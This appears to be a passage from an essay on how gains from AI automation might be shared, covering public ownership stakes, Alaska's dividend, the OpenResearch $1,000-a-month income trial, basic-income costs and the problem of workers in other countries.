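Cash gives people some power too, since they can spend it on a lawyer, a newspaper or a campaign, but it doesn't let them decide what the machines are used for. A public stake could, but only if the shares carry votes and the public controls whoever casts them. Norwegians control their oil fund through an elected parliament, whereas a dictator could hold the same shares in the people's name and ignore what the people want.

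Public ownership doesn't make the payments permanent either. Alaska has paid its residents an equal dividend from its oil fund almost every year since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022 because the state was short of money, and Alaska's supreme court upheld the cut.

### What $1,000 a month did

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped fund, ran one of the largest tests of a guaranteed income in the United States. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with household incomes averaging just under $30,000 a year. It gave 1,000 of them, chosen by lottery, $1,000 a month for three years, from late 2020 to late 2023. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as a comparison group.

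Eva Vivalt and her colleagues reported in 2024 that people who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the comparison group, and the share who worked at all was two percentage points lower. Most of the time they gained went to leisure. Not counting the payments, they earned about $1,500 less a year than the comparison group, but they received $11,400 more in payments, so they were still almost $10,000 ahead. They spent more on food, rent and transport, and gave more help to other people.

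The effects on suffering were weaker. Recipients reported less stress and mental distress in the first year, but the difference disappeared by the second year. The researchers found no clear improvement in physical health. Recipients getting used to the money may explain some of this, or $1,000 a month may have been too little to solve the problems that distressed them most. The trial also took place during the pandemic, when many families in both groups were receiving other help.

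The drop in work is a real drawback today, but it would hardly matter in an economy where machines did everything, so we can learn little about that future from the trial's best-known result. The trial also didn't test whether cash can permanently replace a wage, since most participants could work and knew that the payments would end. Growiec and colleagues report that trials elsewhere have generally found improved wellbeing and small effects on work, but that no country has made a basic income permanent.

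Owners might share the gains partly because growth would make sharing more affordable. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, roughly a tenth of the country's output. If output grew a hundredfold, the same payments would cost roughly a thousandth of it.

### People in other countries

All these schemes cover only one country unless someone extends them. Suppose AI replaces a call-centre worker in Manila who served American customers. The savings go to a company in the United States, which pays its taxes there. American voters might support spending those taxes on American workers, but they have no political reason to include the worker in Manila. The Philippine government, meanwhile, may have no company to tax.

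A country's inequality figures can improve while its total income falls. Suppose nine people in a country earn 20 each and a factory owner earns 120. A foreign company then takes over the factory and sends the profits abroad, leaving the former owner earning 20 like everyone else. Incomes are now equal, but their total has dropped from 300 to 200. Growiec and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, and point out that it makes no difference to the people left behind whether the missing income goes to foreigners or to AI systems that act for themselves.

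If one country taxes capital heavily, the capital can move to another. Albrecht quotes Trammell and Patel's view that a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. Governments have never agreed on anything so ambitious, and each has a reason to refuse to join. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that a country which taxes its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind rivals that let their own companies reinvest the money.

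Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal that needs less cooperation, in which companies would pay into a country's fund according to how much they sell there, wherever they are based. An AI company could avoid paying only by giving up its customers there. This would help India or Brazil, where companies want to sell, much more than Chad, where few people could buy. Governments can also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway does through its oil fund, but the countries that most need such a fund have the least money to start one.
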